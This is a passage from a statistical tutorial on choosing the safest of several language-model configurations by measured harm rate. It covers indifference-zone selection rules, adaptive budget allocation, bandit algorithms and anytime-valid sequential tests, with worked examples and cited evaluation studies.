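For harm rates, this rule assigns the most runs to the configurations the team is least likely to deploy, because the variance rises with the rate. With δ at one percentage point, A gets about 1,190 runs and H about 10,800, even though H already looks bad after a hundred. The total is about 43,700 runs, compared with 17,500 for the one-stage rule, which assumed a variance that is adequate for A and B but too low for most of the configurations.

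A small first stage causes a worse problem. If a configuration produces no harmful output in its first 100 runs, its estimated variance is zero, so the rule gives it no more runs and its final estimated harm rate is also zero. This happens to B about 13 percent of the time. Across all seven rivals, such results alone would lead the team to deploy the wrong configuration about 16 percent of the time, about three times the error rate that P* allows. Rinott's proof assumes normal data, in which an estimated variance of exactly zero does not occur. A first stage of 500 runs practically removes the problem at these harm rates.

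Goldsman and colleagues describe a procedure that screens out weak options before Rinott's second stage. It allots half of the permitted error to each stage. After 500 runs of each configuration, it compares every pair and drops the one with the higher observed harm rate if the difference exceeds an allowance for chance minus δ. Subtracting δ makes it easier to drop a configuration. At the expected counts, only A and B survive, and the second stage brings the total to about 7,300 runs. If B had produced one or two more harmful outputs in the first stage, it would have been dropped too, and the test would have ended with A after 4,000 runs.

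### Dropping configurations along the way

Edward Paulson's procedure of 1964 checks the results after every round, in which each surviving configuration gets one run. Like Bechhofer, he assumed a known, common variance. In each round, the team drops any configuration whose count of harmful outputs exceeds the lowest count by a margin that shrinks as the test goes on. After n rounds the margin is

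a − λn, where a = σ² ln((k − 1)/α)/(δ − λ)

Here k is the number of configurations, α is 1 − P*, and λ is any number between 0 and δ. For the eight configurations, with a variance of 0.02 and λ set to half of δ, the margin starts at just under 20 harmful outputs and shrinks by one every 200 rounds. If the counts follow the true rates, the procedure eliminates H after about 210 rounds, E after 440, C after 790 and B after 1,320. The test then takes about 5,300 runs in total. It must end by round 3,954, when the margin reaches zero.

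The logarithm comes from splitting the permitted error α equally among the best configuration's seven comparisons. In each comparison, the chance that the worse configuration ever gets far enough ahead to eliminate the best is at most α/7.

Kim and Nelson's 2001 procedure does the same without a known variance. After a first stage of n₀ runs per configuration, it estimates the variance S² of the run-by-run differences between each pair of configurations. Each pair then gets a limit N = h²S²/δ², where h² = (n₀ − 1)[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1], which is 8.57 for k = 8 and n₀ = 500. After r rounds, the team drops a configuration if its observed harm rate exceeds another surviving configuration's by more than δ(N − r)/2r. Each pair's margin reaches zero at round N, so the test must end.

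The table gives the number of runs for each configuration if observed harm rates match the true ones. Here δ is one percentage point, P* is 95 percent, and any first stage has 500 runs. Figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Configuration | One stage, variance 0.02 | Rinott | Screening, then Rinott | Kim and Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,190 | 1,190 | 1,440 | 840 |
| B | 2,190 | 2,350 | 2,850 | 840 |
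| C | 2,190 | 3,490 | 500 | 670 |
| D | 2,190 | 4,610 | 500 | 590 |
| E | 2,190 | 5,700 | 500 | 550 |
| F | 2,190 | 6,770 | 500 | 520 |
| G | 2,190 | 8,830 | 500 | 500 |
| H | 2,190 | 10,800 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 17,520 | 43,740 | 7,290 | 5,010 |

Real tests would scatter around these totals, and B's elimination would vary most. Statisticians have built sequential rules specifically for yes-or-no results. Paulson (1967), in *Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*, reported simulations suggesting that his procedures need substantially fewer observations. Levin and Robbins (1981), in *Selecting the highest probability in binomial or multinomial trials*, used the expected success rate of the chosen option to compare rules with and without elimination. This measure is closer to simple regret than to the probability of correct selection.

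### The same prompts for every configuration

Simulation researchers use the term *common random numbers* for testing all options under the same random conditions. For language models, this means extending the paired comparison from two configurations to all of them.

Rinott's rule cannot use shared prompts to reduce variance, because it assumes independent results and uses each configuration's variance separately. Kim and Nelson's procedure can, because it uses the variance of the differences between configurations. If the prompts that draw harm from a safer configuration always draw it from the less safe ones too, the variance of the difference between A and B falls from 0.0295 to 0.0099. In that case, at the expected counts, all seven rivals are eliminated at the first check, after 500 rounds, and the test ends at the team's limit of 4,000 runs. If harmful prompts overlap only partly,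 as in the earlier example in which A and B each fail half the time on their weak prompts, B is not eliminated until about round 570.

Pairing can also increase the variance if configurations tend to fail on different prompts, but the increase is very small at low harm rates. Even if A and B never failed on the same prompt, the variance of their difference would rise only from 0.0295 to 0.0299.

Nelson and Matejcik's 1995 two-stage rule also uses shared prompts, but it pools all pairs into one variance estimate. In the fully overlapping case, pairs that include G or H raise that estimate to about 0.035, so the rule requires about 1,900 prompts per configuration. With the variance for A and B alone, it would require about 540.

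The team still needs to compare configurations on the same prompts after some drop out, or if a procedure gives some more runs than others. Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, keep the scenarios (here, prompts) in a fixed order and run each option on its next unused scenario. Any two options then share all the scenarios used for the less-tested one.

### When the gap is smaller than the indifference zone

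The indifference-zone guarantee barely covers the example, because B's rate is exactly one percentage point worse than A's. If B's rate were 1.9 percent, the guarantee would not apply, and the team could not know this.

A rule that is good at finding a clear winner won't necessarily choose something nearly as good when there is no clear winner. Eckman and Henderson (2018) show this in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* with a deliberately odd rule that picks the leader if it is well ahead, and otherwise picks at random from the options outside the top two. The rule takes enough samples to meet the indifference-zone guarantee, but if two configurations are nearly tied for safest, it tends to pick one of the worse ones.

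The stronger guarantee of good selection covers such cases, since it holds whatever the true rates are. Eckman and Henderson show that the indifference-zone guarantee implies good selection for rules without elimination when results are independent. A configuration is good if its harm rate is within δ of the lowest, and bad otherwise. If the best configuration beats every bad one, the winner must be good. The chance that the best beats every bad one does not depend on the other good configurations' rates, so it would be the same if those configurations were all exactly δ worse than the best. The indifference-zone guarantee would then apply, and the best would beat every other configuration, including the bad ones, with probability at least P*.

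This argument covers Rinott's rule and Sobel and Huyett's, and Goldsman and colleagues prove the same result for Bechhofer's rule by another route. It does not cover elimination, where the number of runs one configuration gets depends on how the others do, so improving one configuration can help another. For example, suppose a rule tests three configurations briefly, keeps the two that look best, and then tests those two at length. If the worst configuration improves a little, it will eliminate the best more often, and the middle one then wins.

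Eckman and Henderson report that the published proof of good selection for Kim and Nelson's procedure is incorrect. This leaves the property unproved but doesn't show that the procedure chooses badly. Other researchers have shown that Paulson's procedure can be modified to guarantee good selection, but only by widening the margins, which makes it use far more runs than necessary. Ma and Henderson (2017), in *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection*, instead keep testing every option until confidence limits show that the leader is within δ of the best.

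Even a guarantee of good selection does not limit how bad the other 5 percent of choices can be. A rule that picks A 95 percent of the time and H the rest would meet the guarantee with an average regret of 0.45 points. If it picked B instead of H, its average regret would be only 0.05 points. None of the standard rules picks H that often, since H almost never looks best.

### Setting the zone as a difference or a ratio

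A one-point zone is too wide for the rare version of the example, where all eight rates lie between 0.1 and 1 percent. Even H is within a point of A, so a team could meet the guarantee of good selection by choosing at random. If the team reduced δ to 0.1 points, Bechhofer's formula with a variance of 0.002 would require about 21,900 runs per configuration.

The team could instead set the zone as a ratio, requiring the procedure to find the best configuration whenever every other one has at least twice its harm rate. Goldsman and colleagues describe rules of this kind for a related problem, finding the most probable of several categories. A ratio is arguably closer to how people think about safety, since a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the number of people harmed.

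With a ratio guarantee, the number of runs needed depends on the rate of the best configuration. With P* at 95 percent and seven rivals at exactly twice the best rate, a one-stage test needs about 1,700 runs per configuration if the best rate is 1 percent, 17,000 if it is 0.1 percent, and 170,000 if it is 0.01 percent. In each case the best configuration produces about 17 harmful outputs and each rival about 34. No fixed number of runs can give a ratio guarantee for every possible rate, so the team has to assume a lowest plausible rate or keep testing until it has seen enough harmful outputs. A guarantee based on a difference δ has a known worst case, but the team needs a rough idea of the rates to choose a sensible δ.

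### Small counts and the normal approximation

Nearly all of these formulas treat observed rates as normally distributed. At 2,190 runs, A produces about 22 harmful outputs, enough for the approximation to be adequate. Simulation researchers often average results in batches so that each batch average is roughly normal, but a batch of 100 runs of A has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful outputs. Goldsman and colleagues consider moderate departures from normality harmless, but say performance "seriously deteriorates" when runs within one option are not independent. Repeated or near-duplicate prompts are therefore a greater danger for a safety team than non-normality, unless counts are so low that zeros are common.

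In *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, their tutorial of the same year, Eckman and Henderson describe a rule that avoids the approximation altogether and works for any results between 0 and 1. The rule is to run each option (2/δ²) ln(2k/α) times and pick the one with the best average, which guarantees good selection. For the eight configurations, that is about 115,000 runs each, four times as many as Bechhofer's formula requires with the worst-case variance. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) treats a later elimination rule with non-normal data, but its result is exact only in the limit.

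*Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) names the lack of a maximum number of runs as a drawback of indifference-zone methods. A team limited to 4,000 runs can still use Bechhofer's formula in reverse to find the smallest indifference zone that 500 runs per configuration will support. With a variance of 0.02, that zone is 2.1 percentage points, so the team could state with 95 percent confidence that its chosen configuration is within 2.1 points of the safest. With the worst-case variance, the zone widens to 7.4 points.

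## Dividing a fixed budget among the configurations as results come in

With 500 runs per configuration, H uses an eighth of the budget, although 100 runs would be enough to show that it is not the safest. Moving runs from H, G and F to A and B loses little certainty about H, G and F and improves the comparison between A and B, which is the one that matters. The team has to decide how many runs to move before it knows which configurations are A and B.

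### The allocation rule when the rates are known

*Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2000) gives a rule known as *optimal computing budget allocation*, which divides a fixed total of runs to maximize the probability of correct selection.

Call the best configuration b. For each rival i, let Δᵢ be its gap, σᵢ² the variance of one run and Nᵢ its number of runs. The difference between the two observed harm rates then has variance

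sᵢ² = σ_b²/N_b + σᵢ²/Nᵢ

and the rival looks safer than b with probability Φ(−Δᵢ/sᵢ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability of correct selection has no simple formula when there are several rivals. But the chance of a wrong choice is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the rule minimises the sum instead.

At the minimum, one extra run must reduce the sum by the same amount wherever the team spends it, since otherwise moving a run would help. A run of rival i reduces only that rival's term, while a run of b reduces every term. Setting the two effects equal gives

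N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²)

with the sum taken over all rivals. To divide the runs among the rivals, Chen and colleagues assume that b gets many more runs than any one of them, so that sᵢ² is close to σᵢ²/Nᵢ. With a large budget, each rival's term then shrinks roughly as exp(−NᵢΔᵢ²/2σᵢ²). The slowest term soon makes up nearly the whole sum, so the best plan makes all of them shrink at the same speed, which requires

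Nᵢ proportional to σᵢ²/Δᵢ²

A rival therefore gets twice as many runs if its results have twice the variance, and four times as many if its gap is half as wide.

In the eight-configuration example, B has a variance of 0.0196 and a gap of 0.01, and dividing the variance by the square of the gap gives 196. The same calculation gives 73 for C, 43 for D, 30 for E, 23 for F, 15 for G and 11 for H, and the formula for N_b gives 148 for A. These figures total about 538, so the team multiplies each by 7.4 to use all 4,000 runs. A gets about 1,100 runs, B 1,460, C 540 and H 80.

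By the normal approximation, equal allocation picks A 89 percent of the time and this rule picks it 96 percent of the time. Equal allocation would need about 7,100 runs to do as well. The exact binomial probabilities are slightly higher, 90 and 97 percent, because the normal approximation overstates the chance that the worst configurations look safer than A. For H, it gives a chance of about one in 300, when the true chance is nearer one in 2,000.

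The rule relies on the assumption that the best configuration gets many more runs than any rival, but here B gets more runs than A, the best one. The rule is therefore an approximation, but it still saves most of the runs that equal allocation wastes.

### A plan that is best only in the long run

Glynn and Juneja removed the normal approximation in 2004 by using large-deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the sample grows. Suppose b gets a share α_b of the T runs in the budget and rival i gets a share αᵢ. For yes-or-no results, the chance that the rival looks safer falls roughly as exp(−T·Gᵢ), where

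Gᵢ = the minimum over x of α_b·d(x, p_b) + αᵢ·d(x, pᵢ)

d(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The function d measures how surprising an observed rate of x would be if the true rate were p. The minimum corresponds to the least surprising way for the two observed rates to be equal. The best division of the budget makes the smallest Gᵢ as large as possible.

For the eight configurations, that division is about 1,520 runs for A, 1,660 for B, 350 for C and 39 for H. No other fixed division makes the error fall faster as the budget grows. With 4,000 runs, however, it finds A only about 92 percent of the time, which is worse than the simpler rule. H has a 1.6 percent chance of having no failures in its 39 runs, which would make it look safer than A. The exponent determines which plan is best only when the budget is so large that such accidents hardly ever happen.

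### Estimating the rates on the way

Both calculations use the true harm rates, which the team doesn't know. In practice, the team starts with a small sample from each configuration, estimates the rates and variances, and applies the rule to the estimates. It then divides the next batch of runs accordingly, updates the estimates, and repeats until the budget is used up.

Low harm rates cause problems at the start because a configuration's first runs may show no harm. After 50 runs each, the chance of having seen no harm is 61 percent for A, 36 percent for B and 22 percent for C. As under Rinott's rule, a configuration with no observed harm would then get no more runs. If two configurations tie for the lowest observed rate, the estimated gap between them is zero and the formula for their share is undefined.

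The team can avoid both problems by adding half a harmful output and half a harmless one to each configuration's counts, and by treating any gap below some minimum, such as the indifference zone, as equal to that minimum. Bad luck can still mislead the team, since A has a 1.4 percent chance of producing three or more harmful outputs in its first 50 runs. A would then look about as bad as F and get few runs in the next batch, so the mistake would take longer to correct than under equal allocation.

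If the first sample stays small while the total budget grows, the error no longer falls exponentially. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the rare first samples that lead the team to give A or a close rival almost no further runs. The first sample therefore has to grow along with the budget. Glynn and Juneja (2015) made a related criticism of procedures that estimate the exponent from data and then use the estimate as if it were exact.

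Learning along the way also has an advantage over knowing the rates beforehand. In *Better-than-Optimal Simulation Run Allocation?*, Chen, He and Yücesan (2003) compared the allocation rule, fed only with estimates, with the best fixed division calculated from the true means and variances. The rule started with 10 runs per option and added 20 at a time. Over a million repetitions of each test, the probability of correct selection was:

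| Test | Equal allocation | Best fixed division, true values known | Allocation rule, values estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options, 100 runs | 74.0% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| 5 options, 600 runs, best option without noise | 88.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 options, 600 runs, all equally noisy | 78.6% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The sequential rule probably did better because a fixed division can't respond to the results, though Chen, He and Yücesan offer this only as a conjecture. If a rival's average falls close to the leader's, the sequential rule spends more runs on that rival, while the fixed plan doesn't change. In the first two tests the best option had no noise at all, which exaggerates the sequential rule's advantage. The third test is closer to the team's situation, and there the advantage is only 1.2 points. All three tests used normally distributed data, so they don't show how the rule performs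 when early runs contain no harmful results, which makes early estimates of harm rates unreliable.

In the paper, changing each share at random by up to 3.5 percent made almost no difference in the first two tests and raised the result to 86.1 percent in the third. A team therefore doesn't need to calculate the shares very precisely.

### Three algorithms that need no variance estimate

Machine-learning researchers have developed simpler procedures for the same fixed-budget problem. Two of these procedures drop configurations on a schedule that the team writes down before testing.

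Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck introduced *successive rejects* in 2010. It divides the budget into one phase fewer than the number of configurations and drops the worst survivor at the end of each phase. With k configurations and T runs, every survivor has this many runs in total by the end of phase j:

(T − k) / (C(k + 1 − j)), where C = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k

For eight configurations C is 2.218, so each has 225 runs when the first one is dropped. At the next five eliminations, the remaining configurations have 258, 300, 360, 450 and 600 runs each. The last two end with 900 runs each, and the team chooses the one with the lower observed harm rate.

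Karnin, Koren and Somekh's *sequential halving* (2013) uses fewer rounds. The team splits the budget equally among the rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining configurations after each one. Eight configurations need three rounds of about 1,333 runs. All eight get 167 runs each in the first round, the best four get 333 more each in the second, and the best two get another 667 each in the third.

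The table shows how the runs divide if configurations drop out in their true order. The last row gives the approximate chance of choosing A, assuming binomial counts and separate prompts for each configuration.

| Configuration | Equal | Optimal allocation, rates known | Successive rejects | Sequential halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,167 |
| B | 500 | 1,460 | 900 | 1,167 |
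| C | 500 | 540 | 600 | 500 |
| D | 500 | 320 | 450 | 500 |
| E | 500 | 220 | 360 | 167 |
| F | 500 | 170 | 300 | 167 |
| G | 500 | 110 | 258 | 167 |
| H | 500 | 80 | 225 | 167 |
| Chance of choosing A | 90% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Sequential halving does about as well as the allocation rule, and it doesn't require the team to know anything about the rates in advance. Configuration A could drop out in the first round only if at least four worse configurations looked safer after 167 runs each, which almost never happens. The result depends on pooling the runs from all rounds. If the team judged the last two configurations only on their final 667 runs, it would choose A about 92 percent of the time.

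Sequential halving also suits the way teams run evaluations, because it needs only two decisions between batches and the runs within a round can go in parallel. The rule that updates after every few runs would leave the team waiting for results.

*UCB-E*, also from Audibert and Bubeck's 2010 paper, never drops a configuration for good. The letters UCB stand for "upper confidence bound", and E for exploration. Restated for harm rates, the algorithm repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

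1. For each configuration, calculate the observed harm rate minus √(a/N), where N is its number of runs so far and a is a constant.
2. Run the configuration with the lowest result on a new prompt.
3. Update that configuration's observed rate and N.

The algorithm makes a large deduction from the observed harm rate of a configuration with few runs, so it keeps testing that configuration until there is enough evidence that the rate is too high. At the end, the team chooses the configuration with the lowest observed harm rate.

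The constant a controls how widely the algorithm spreads its runs, and is hard to choose. As Tolochinsky and colleagues restate it, the theory requires a to be at most 25(T − k)/(36H), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over all configurations and the best one's Δ is its gap to the runner-up. The team can't calculate H without knowing the gaps. In the example, H is about 25,000, so a can be at most 0.11. If observed rates matched the true ones, a = 0.11 would give A about 3,200 of the 4,000 runs and B 440, too few to tell A and B apart reliably. With a = 1, A would get 1,690 runs, B 850, C 510 and configuration H 80, which is a much more sensible division.

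Audibert and Bubeck's guarantee is no help at this scale. It bounds the chance of a wrong choice by 2Tk·exp(−(T − k)/18H), which for the eight configurations stays above 1 until the budget passes eight million runs. The bound holds for any results between 0 and 1, including very noisy ones, so it does not benefit from the low variance of a 1 or 2 percent harm rate. It shows which features make a problem hard, but the team should judge the algorithms by simulating its own case.

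### Results on language models

Researchers usually test these algorithms by replaying existing results. They take a table of every model's score on every question and reveal one score each time the algorithm selects a run. This lets them repeat a test many times without paying for new runs.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025) did this with UCB-E in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, using six tables of 103 to 205 candidates and about 800 to 1,500 questions. In some tables the candidates were different models. In others they were different prompts for one model, which is close to the safety team's problem. Testing 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics questions takes 78 hours on a graphics processor. The adaptive methods identified the best candidate with 5 to 15 percent of the full number of runs, while equal sampling needed at least 90 percent on some tables.

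A team with eight configurations should expect a smaller saving. Most of those 100 to 200 candidates are far behind the leader, and the algorithm skips nearly all the runs a full evaluation would give them. The 5 to 15 percent is also a share of the full table, which may be larger than necessary. In the eight-configuration example, the comparable reduction is from about 7,100 runs to 4,000.

Zhou and colleagues measure the difficulty of each table by H, leaving out the best candidate's term, and get values from 966 to 107,445. H is about 15,000 for the eight configurations, between its values for 103 model settings on everyday physics questions (10,273) and 122 settings on mathematics questions (20,562). But H doesn't account for variance. A score near 50 percent has a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the safety example is far easier than a table with the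 same H and scores near 50 percent.

Replays of human judgements support the same conclusion. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) replayed 37 campaigns in which people had scored machine translations, with 15 models and 570 items on average. It measured how well each method recovered the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and mistakes among the top models count most. Equal allocation scored 0.924 and successive rejects 0.949. Choosing the next model with probability inversely proportional to its current rank scored 0.951. A method given the true ranking also scored 0.951, so a cleverer rule would not have scored higher.

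These results hold only when the items come in random order. When the easy items came first, successive rejects fell to 0.749, well below the 0.873 for equal allocation. The better models stayed in longer and were tested on the harder items, which lowered their averages, while the models eliminated early were averaged over easy items only. Fitting a difficulty for each item and comparing models on the full set raised successive rejects to 0.912.

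The same thing would happen if a safety team sorted its prompts from mild to severe attacks. A would stay in the evaluation longest, face the severe attacks and look worse than a configuration that was dropped before reaching them. The team can prevent this by shuffling the prompts once before giving every configuration the same sequence, as in Görder and Kolonko's method.

Zouhar and colleagues also warn that human scorers may become stricter as the weak models drop out and the outputs they see improve. A reviewer who sees mostly harmless answers late in a test may likewise start to mark borderline ones as harmful, so the team should keep mixing in outputs from the early rounds.

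### Predicting results to save runs

In a table of scores, models tend to fail on the same questions, so a model's result on one question helps to predict its result on similar ones. Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm uses this to fill in the missing scores by *low-rank factorisation*, which describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts a score by combining the two lists. The algorithm fits several factorisations to slightly different parts of the data and runs the questions where their predictions differ most. It did better than plain UCB-E when the top candidates were close, but worse on the easier tables.

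The predictions may be systematically too low or too high. Suppose a configuration has answered 400 of 1,000 prompts and produced 4 harmful outputs, and the model predicts 3 more on the other 600. Counting the predictions as results gives a harm rate of 0.7 percent. If the true number on those 600 prompts is 6, the rate is 1 percent, and averaging over the predictions will not reveal the error.

PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, corrects for this. Each time it runs a new prompt, it subtracts the prediction from the real result and multiplies the difference by the number of prompts not yet run, here 600. It adds this to the observed and predicted totals and divides by 1,000. A single estimate can be far off, since one unexpected harmful output adds 60 percentage points. But the estimates are right on average, however good or bad the predictions are, and PULSE averages them over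 all the runs of a configuration. It also gives the predictions a weight between 0 and 1, based on past results, and lowers it when the predictions are poor.

Good predictions can reduce the variance to as little as 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between predicted and real results. Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on correctness scores for 4,400 models. They fitted the question descriptions on the older half of the models, then searched for the best model in groups of 1,000 newer ones, where the top two differed by one to three percentage points. To find the best model 95 percent of the time, PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer calls than UCB-E. The version that counted uncorrected predictions as results did worst throughout, even compared with UCB-E, which uses no predictions.

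The team's gain would depend on how predictable harm is. In the earlier example, 2 percent of prompts break A half the time and the rest never do. Even a model that perfectly identified the 2 percent couldn't predict whether A would fail on a given attempt, so r² is at most about 0.5 and the variance falls by at most about half. To identify those prompts, the team would also need results for many other models on the same prompts. Eight configurations provide very little information about thousands of prompts, unless the team has kept records of earlier tests.

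Better estimates for each configuration also don't guarantee a better choice, because the choice depends on errors in the differences between configurations. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied how to divide a limited number of human labels using an automatic judge's scores and a small first sample. The first sample reduced the estimation error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but it helped in only one of eight cases on data about people's preferences between answers. In their ranking tests, lower error for each system did not always improve the choice of the best one.

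### Choosing prompts within one configuration

The methods so far are for choosing which configuration to run next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which prompt to repeat when evaluating a single system. This suits a team with a fixed list of prompts that the assistant must handle correctly.

Their method estimates how many prompts on the list have a pass rate above a threshold, for example a refusal rate above 95 percent. For each prompt, it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown pass rate and updates it after every run. After p passes in n runs, the distribution is Beta(½ + p, ½ + n − p). This distribution gives the probability γ that the pass rate exceeds the threshold, and γ(1 − γ) measures the uncertainty about that prompt. The next run goes to the prompt where it should reduce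 this uncertainty most.

On two agent benchmarks, one with 27 web-search questions from GAIA and the other with 15 simulated household tasks, this took 43 to 44 percent fewer runs on average than running every prompt equally often. The GAIA agent passed 17 of the 27 questions in a single run, but across repeated runs only about six had a pass rate above 90 percent.

The method saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, at a refusal-rate threshold of 95 percent. The model under test, GPT-4o mini, refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. Confirming that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95 percent takes dozens of runs even if the model never fails, and about 95 prompts needed this confirmation, so changing the order could save little. At thresholds of 80 percent or less, a few refusals settle most prompts, and the method saved 54 to 84 percent. Adaptive choice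 of prompts therefore saves least when the standard is strict and nearly every prompt meets it, which is when a safety team is likely to want it most.

The average also hid a serious weakness in the same test. With 90 percent probability, GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the requests less than 2 percent of the time, so someone who repeated that request would get a harmful answer almost at once.

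Choosing prompts separately for two systems makes them hard to compare, because each gets a different mix of runs. Kher and colleagues also tested a joint rule, which runs both systems on whichever prompt gives the largest combined reduction in uncertainty. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 runs per system, the joint rule identified the better system in 84 percent of trials, compared with 73 percent for equal allocation. Choosing prompts separately did better, at 92 percent, but the two systems then almost never had the same runs.

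A wrong statistical model does more harm when testing is adaptive. In a further experiment, Kher and colleagues studied automatic judges that rate answers from 1 to 5. They simulated the calls by drawing from each judge's own probabilities, so the true values were known exactly. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave some answers mostly very high or very low ratings. A statistical model that assumed a single peak in the ratings could not represent this, and its 90 percent intervals contained the true value in only 13 to 23 percent of trials. Adaptive sampling made this worse because it concentrated runs on the uncertain answers, which the model described badly, so its intervals narrowed around wrong values sooner. A more flexible model that allowed any pattern of ratings had intervals that contained the true value in 98 to 100 percent of trials.

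A yes-or-no harm label leaves less room for this error, because the probability of harm fully determines the distribution of a single result. The error can still occur with statistical models that share information between prompts or link configurations by their settings. It can also affect a team that stops testing as soon as one configuration looks safest, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of runs did not depend on the results.

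## Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A team that watches its results come in will want to stop as soon as one configuration looks safest, but this makes it more likely to report a difference that does not exist. Suppose configurations A and B have the same harm rate, and the team tests the difference after each batch of runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. With one look, the chance of reporting a false difference is 5 percent. With equally spaced looks, it rises to about 8 percent for two looks, 14 percent for five and 19 percent for ten.

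Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a trial of a reading app that had no effect, checking the p-value after every 10 pupils per group up to 1,000. In 37.6 percent of 20,000 repetitions, the p-value fell below 0.05 at one or more of the 100 looks, compared with 5.1 percent for a single test at the end. More looks raise this rate further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously will reject a true null hypothesis with probability one. This happens because the observed difference between two groups with equal true rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

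Clinical trials deal with this by planning in advance when to check the results. In a group-sequential design with two checks, the evaluator might require p below 0.005 halfway and below 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. This suits a team that knows it will check twice, but the 5 percent limit no longer holds if someone adds an unplanned check or extends the test because the result was nearly significant.

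### A test as a bet

Another kind of test allows any number of looks at the data. An imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis before each result arrives. The odds make the game fair if the null hypothesis is true, and she can never lose more than she has. In that case her average wealth is one dollar, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. If the null hypothesis is false and she bets sensibly, her wealth tends to grow large, so it measures the evidence against the null hypothesis.

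Statisticians call such a wealth an *e-process*, meaning a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 at any stopping time. By *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the bettor starts with one dollar and leaves as soon as she has 20. If she got there more than one time in 20, her average wealth on leaving would exceed one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. A team that rejects the null hypothesis only when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false positive, however often it checks the results.

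The same idea gives an interval for the unknown rate. The team places one bet against each possible value and, after each run, keeps the values whose bets have not yet reached 20. The bet against the true value has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so with probability at least 95 percent, the intervals at all sample sizes contain the true value. Such a series of intervals is called a *confidence sequence*.

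This freedom reduces statistical power. Patra and Jha's e-process gave false positives in only 2.2 percent of trials, but it was slow to detect a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. By 200 pupils per group, it had detected the effect in 21 percent of trials, while a test planned for 200 would detect it in 52 percent. By 400 pupils per group, the figures were 48 and 81 percent, and by 1,000 the e-process reached 92 percent. An ordinary test is better for a team that knows its sample size and will look only once.

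### A betting test for two configurations

The team can apply this to A and B with a paired comparison. For each new prompt, let D be 1 if only B's answer is harmful, −1 if only A's is, and 0 if the two agree. The null hypothesis is that B's harm rate is no higher than A's, so the average of D is zero or less. The bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after each prompt

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λD)

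As in McNemar's test, only discordant prompts, those on which exactly one configuration fails, change the bettor's wealth. With λ = 0.5, a prompt on which only B fails multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and a prompt on which only A fails halves it. She may use past results to change λ between prompts, but she must set it before seeing the next result.

The best stake is the share of discordant prompts that go against B minus the share that go against A. The team does not know these shares, or even which configuration is worse. It can avoid guessing by dividing the first dollar evenly among bettors with every stake from −1 to 1, where a negative stake bets that A is worse. After b prompts on which only B failed and c on which only A failed, their combined wealth is

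2^(b + c) × b! × c! / (b + c + 1)!

This version tests whether the two harm rates are equal. The table compares both bets with the exact two-sided p-value from a single look.

| Only B harmful | Only A harmful | Exact p-value | Wealth, λ = 0.5 | Wealth, all stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
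| 20 | 5 | 0.004 | 103.9 | 24.3 |

A team that looked at the results only once, at 10 prompts against 2, could report a significant difference, but a team that has been checking the results throughout needs stronger evidence.

In the earlier example where A and B each fail half the time on their weak prompts, B is the one that fails on three in four discordant prompts, so the best stake is 0.5. With that stake, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,200 prompts on average. The combined bet needs about 1,800 prompts if the counts match the true rates. The fixed-size test needed 1,560 and would miss the difference one time in five. When A is compared with H, which is much worse, the combined bet needs only about 110 prompts, and the team doesn't have to know beforehand that the gap is large.

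To get a confidence sequence for the gap between B and A, the team replaces D in the formula with D − m for each candidate gap m and limits the stakes so that the wealth can't become negative. Confidence sequences can also combine an automatic judge's scores with human audits.

### Dropping configurations as the evidence arrives

With eight configurations, the team can run a bet for every ordered pair and drop a configuration once a bet that it is worse than another remaining configuration reaches the threshold. As in Paulson's procedure, the team splits the permitted error among A's seven comparisons, which raises the threshold from 20 to 7/0.05 = 140. In the same partly overlapping example, B would drop out after about 1,960 prompts on average, so A and B alone would use nearly all of the 4,000 budgeted runs.

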